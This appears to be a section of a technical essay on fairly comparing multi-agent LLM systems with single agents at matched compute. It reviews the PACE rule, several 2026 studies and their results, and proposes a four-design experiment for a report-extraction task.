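*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how an unequal comparison can mislead. A small Llama model scored 40.8% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, when it answered each question once. Five copies of the model scored 56.7% after a debate, so discussion appears to add 16 points. But a majority vote among 16 separate answers, with no discussion, scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens (about 14,000 per question, compared with 19,600).

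PACE, which stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, asks researchers to record six resources for each design:

- reasoning tokens
- total tokens, both input and output
- money
- time
- independent attempts at the answer
- calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that tests code

No experiment can hold all six equal, so researchers have to declare which ones they will match before seeing any results. They can credit a group with a gain if a single-agent baseline used at least as much of each declared resource and still scored lower. They can rule the gain out if a baseline used no more of each resource and scored at least as high. Any other outcome leaves it undecided whether the group produced a gain.

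This rule makes Tran and Kiela's results easier to interpret. Their caps didn't equalise token use, but the single agent generally used fewer thinking tokens than the groups, so wherever it did at least as well, the result rules out a gain from using a group. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every cap, by 3 points at 10,000 tokens. The debate reported 6,615 thinking tokens per question and the single agent 1,522, so we can't tell whether the discussion or the extra tokens produced the improvement.

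Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reviewed nine published studies with 516 group configurations. Eight of them compared groups with single agents that had several attempts or were matched to the group on a resource. Across those 474 comparisons, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they scored no higher than the single agents in 74% of cases. The groups' average was lower in each of the eight studies. In the ninth, which compared designs at roughly similar cost, groups scored 2.0 points higher. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent had several attempts.

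The average mostly reflects comparisons with several attempts, where the groups trailed by 5.1 points. Where researchers had matched a resource, the gap was only 1.2 points. The nine studies aren't a representative sample either. Six were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Most of the comparisons involve exam questions, mathematics or short factual answers, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that they are of little use for judging long tasks in which each agent has its own context. The −4.2 average is therefore a strong reason to distrust a gain measured against a single attempt that used fewer resources, but it is only weak evidence that subagents will do worse at reading.

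### When messages can add information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the same inequality to show why debating a shared text differs from dividing it. Let S be the text that every agent has, and X₁ to Xₖ the extra text that only one agent each has. If the extra text reveals nothing about the answer once S is known, that is, if

I(Y; X₁, …, Xₖ | S) = 0,

then no exchange of messages can reveal anything more about the answer either. Agents can add information by communicating only if they hold different evidence.

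Evidence divided among agents may be worthless until someone combines it. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin and must determine whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing any two tosses still leaves a 50% chance that the total is odd, so they need all three to answer.

The proof doesn't rule out that a debate over shared text could improve a real model's answers. A real model has limited computation and often answers better when it thinks again, which discussion can make it do. But a single agent can also spend its tokens on thinking again, so the vote among 16 answers is the right comparison for the debate on MMLU-Pro.

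Nor does different evidence guarantee a gain. In a test much like HiddenBench, five agents had to choose among four candidates. Four criteria that they all knew favoured the wrong candidate. Six others, of which each agent saw two, tipped the balance to the right one. The small Llama model did as follows on 200 such problems:

| Set-up | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
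| Debate, each agent with part of the evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate, but with messages taken from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Vote among 30 answers, each from part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate scored much higher than voting at almost the same cost, but still below the 25% expected from guessing. Only 6% of the problems had every agent mention all the criteria that the others might lack. Agents did slightly better with messages from unrelated problems than with real ones, perhaps because the real ones mostly repeated the wrong answer and so made agents less likely to change their answers.

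Each of the eight subagents has read five reports that the others haven't, so they have to communicate to produce the table. But a single agent with all 40 reports has the same evidence as the eight subagents combined. The subagents can beat it only if they read that evidence better, they do more work, or the orchestrator organises the work better.

### Tests with documents and tools

How the work is organised can matter more than context or spending. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions whose evidence was spread over files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. Each model ran as a single agent, with and without compaction, and with a planner that delegates to specialist subagents and a verifier that checks their results. The table shows how each technique changed accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost per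 task relative to the same set-up without the technique.

| Models | Habit as single agents | Subagents | Cost | Compaction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | investigate thoroughly | −5.0 | 1.7× | −2.0 | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | often answer without looking | +22.8 | 4.0× | +0.3 | 1.4× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | look, but tend to give up | +1.8 | 2.3× | −1.2 | 1.8× |

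The group cost four times as much as the single agent, so the extra spending is an obvious possible explanation for its 22.8-point gain. Sourati and colleagues tested this by forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the group did. These changes closed at most 37% of the gap, because the agent tended to run one action and then repeat its earlier answer.

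Separate windows don't explain the rest very well either. GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without opening anything, so its context had hardly begun to grow. Sourati and colleagues attribute the gain to a planner that requests evidence and specialists that have to return it. The extra structure hurt the strongest models, which already look for evidence unprompted. The verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers, and GPT-6 Astra's verifier also rejected usable evidence, so the planner sometimes gave no answer.

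The program also compacted the agent's memory by rewriting it after every step, far more often than most systems do, which made all the groups of models repeat more actions. Compaction at sensible moments might have worked better.

*SwarmBench* compares a single agent with a divided group at equal cost, and the group did better. The single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent could reason and revise until it had spent as much as a group made up of a Haiku 4.5 orchestrator and its subagents. On writing long surveys from several papers, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the group scored 40.5. The group also scored higher on web search and on questions about sets of documents that averaged over 200,000 tokens.

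Spending alone therefore didn't explain the gain on these tasks. But the orchestrator could choose its subagents from six different models, so some of the gain may have come from picking a better model for the job. The single agent also had to revise in one growing context, with no compaction mentioned. A fairer comparison would have let it clear that context.

### Four arms for the 40 reports

A developer can separate these explanations by running four designs on the same questions:

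| Design | Context | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | keeps all 40 reports | whatever it uses |
| Compacting agent | saves each record to a file, then compacts after every five reports | whatever it uses |
| Full-budget agent | same as the compacting agent | everything the divided system spends |
| Divided system | an orchestrator and eight subagents with five reports each | whatever it uses |

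The full-budget agent compacts its context because the extra work would otherwise make the context longer, and the agent would read it less well. A single agent can use a large budget this way. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a search agent that summarised its history whenever the window was 80% full ran for an average of 364 steps and scored up to 60.2 on BrowseComp.

Money and output tokens measure the budget better than total tokens here, because the plain agent's total consists mostly of reports it has already read. Money reflects the discount for cached text, and output tokens show how much reasoning each design did. Under the PACE rule, the full-budget agent should get at least as much of both as the divided system.

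The divided system's token count must include planning, briefs, returned results and any work it sends out again. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a strict way to enforce this, in which all agents draw on one pool of output tokens and the run ends when the pool is empty. Hidden reasoning and messages between agents count against the pool.

The full-budget agent needs instructions on how to spend its money as well as a spending limit, since it may otherwise stop early, as Qwen did, or waste its calls, as GPT-5.5 did. In the earlier budget, the divided system cost $0.44 more than an agent that clears old reports, and that difference would pay for rechecking six or seven reports. If the subagents search more than planned and the divided system actually costs $10, the full-budget agent could do the whole job three times and take the majority value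 for each fact.

Everything else should be the same, including the model, the tools, the definition of revenue, the record format and the program that checks quotations. Otherwise the subagents may do better because they were given better instructions.

In each row of the next table, the divided system beats the plain agent by 37 facts to 30. The scores are invented, and the cause of the gain differs from row to row.

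| Plain | Compacting | Full-budget | Divided | Likely cause of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | 37 | 37 | A shorter context, which compaction provides as well |
| 30 | 30 | 37 | 37 | More spending |
| 30 | 34 | 37 | 37 | Partly a shorter context, partly more spending |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 37 | Separate windows, or the way the orchestrator organised the work |
| 30 | 24 | 26 | 37 | Unclear, because compaction lost facts |

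If the compacting agent matches the divided system and costs less, the developer doesn't need to divide the reports, except perhaps for speed. If compaction loses facts, the developer should fix the compaction or let the full-budget agent keep its reports, then run the comparison again.

The row in which only the divided system improves is the strongest evidence for subagents, but the gain could come from the orchestrator's planning rather than the separate windows. To check, the developer can give the orchestrator's eight briefs to a single agent, one after another, without clearing its context in between. That agent has the same plan and has to produce the same records, but in one window. If it also scores 37, the planning produced the gain, but if it stays at 30, the separate windows did.

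A small test won't distinguish these patterns. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a pilot in which a single agent with a matched token budget scored 6.5 points below a divided system on tax decisions, but the result was inconclusive because the pilot had only 40 cases. If two designs disagree on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error with 40 cases is about 14 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 300 cases.

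For the report task, each set of 40 reports counts as one case, because the facts in one table aren't independent. If the difference between two designs varies from set to set with a standard deviation of three facts, 36 sets would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about one fact. At the prices given earlier, running all four designs on 36 sets would cost roughly $540.

Those sets shouldn't include any questions that the developer used to tune the designs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a developer who tries 20 group designs, none of them truly better than the single agent, and keeps the one that does best on 100 questions. The chosen design appeared to beat the single agent in 24.6% of the simulations when judged on those same questions, but in only 2.0% when judged on a separate test set.
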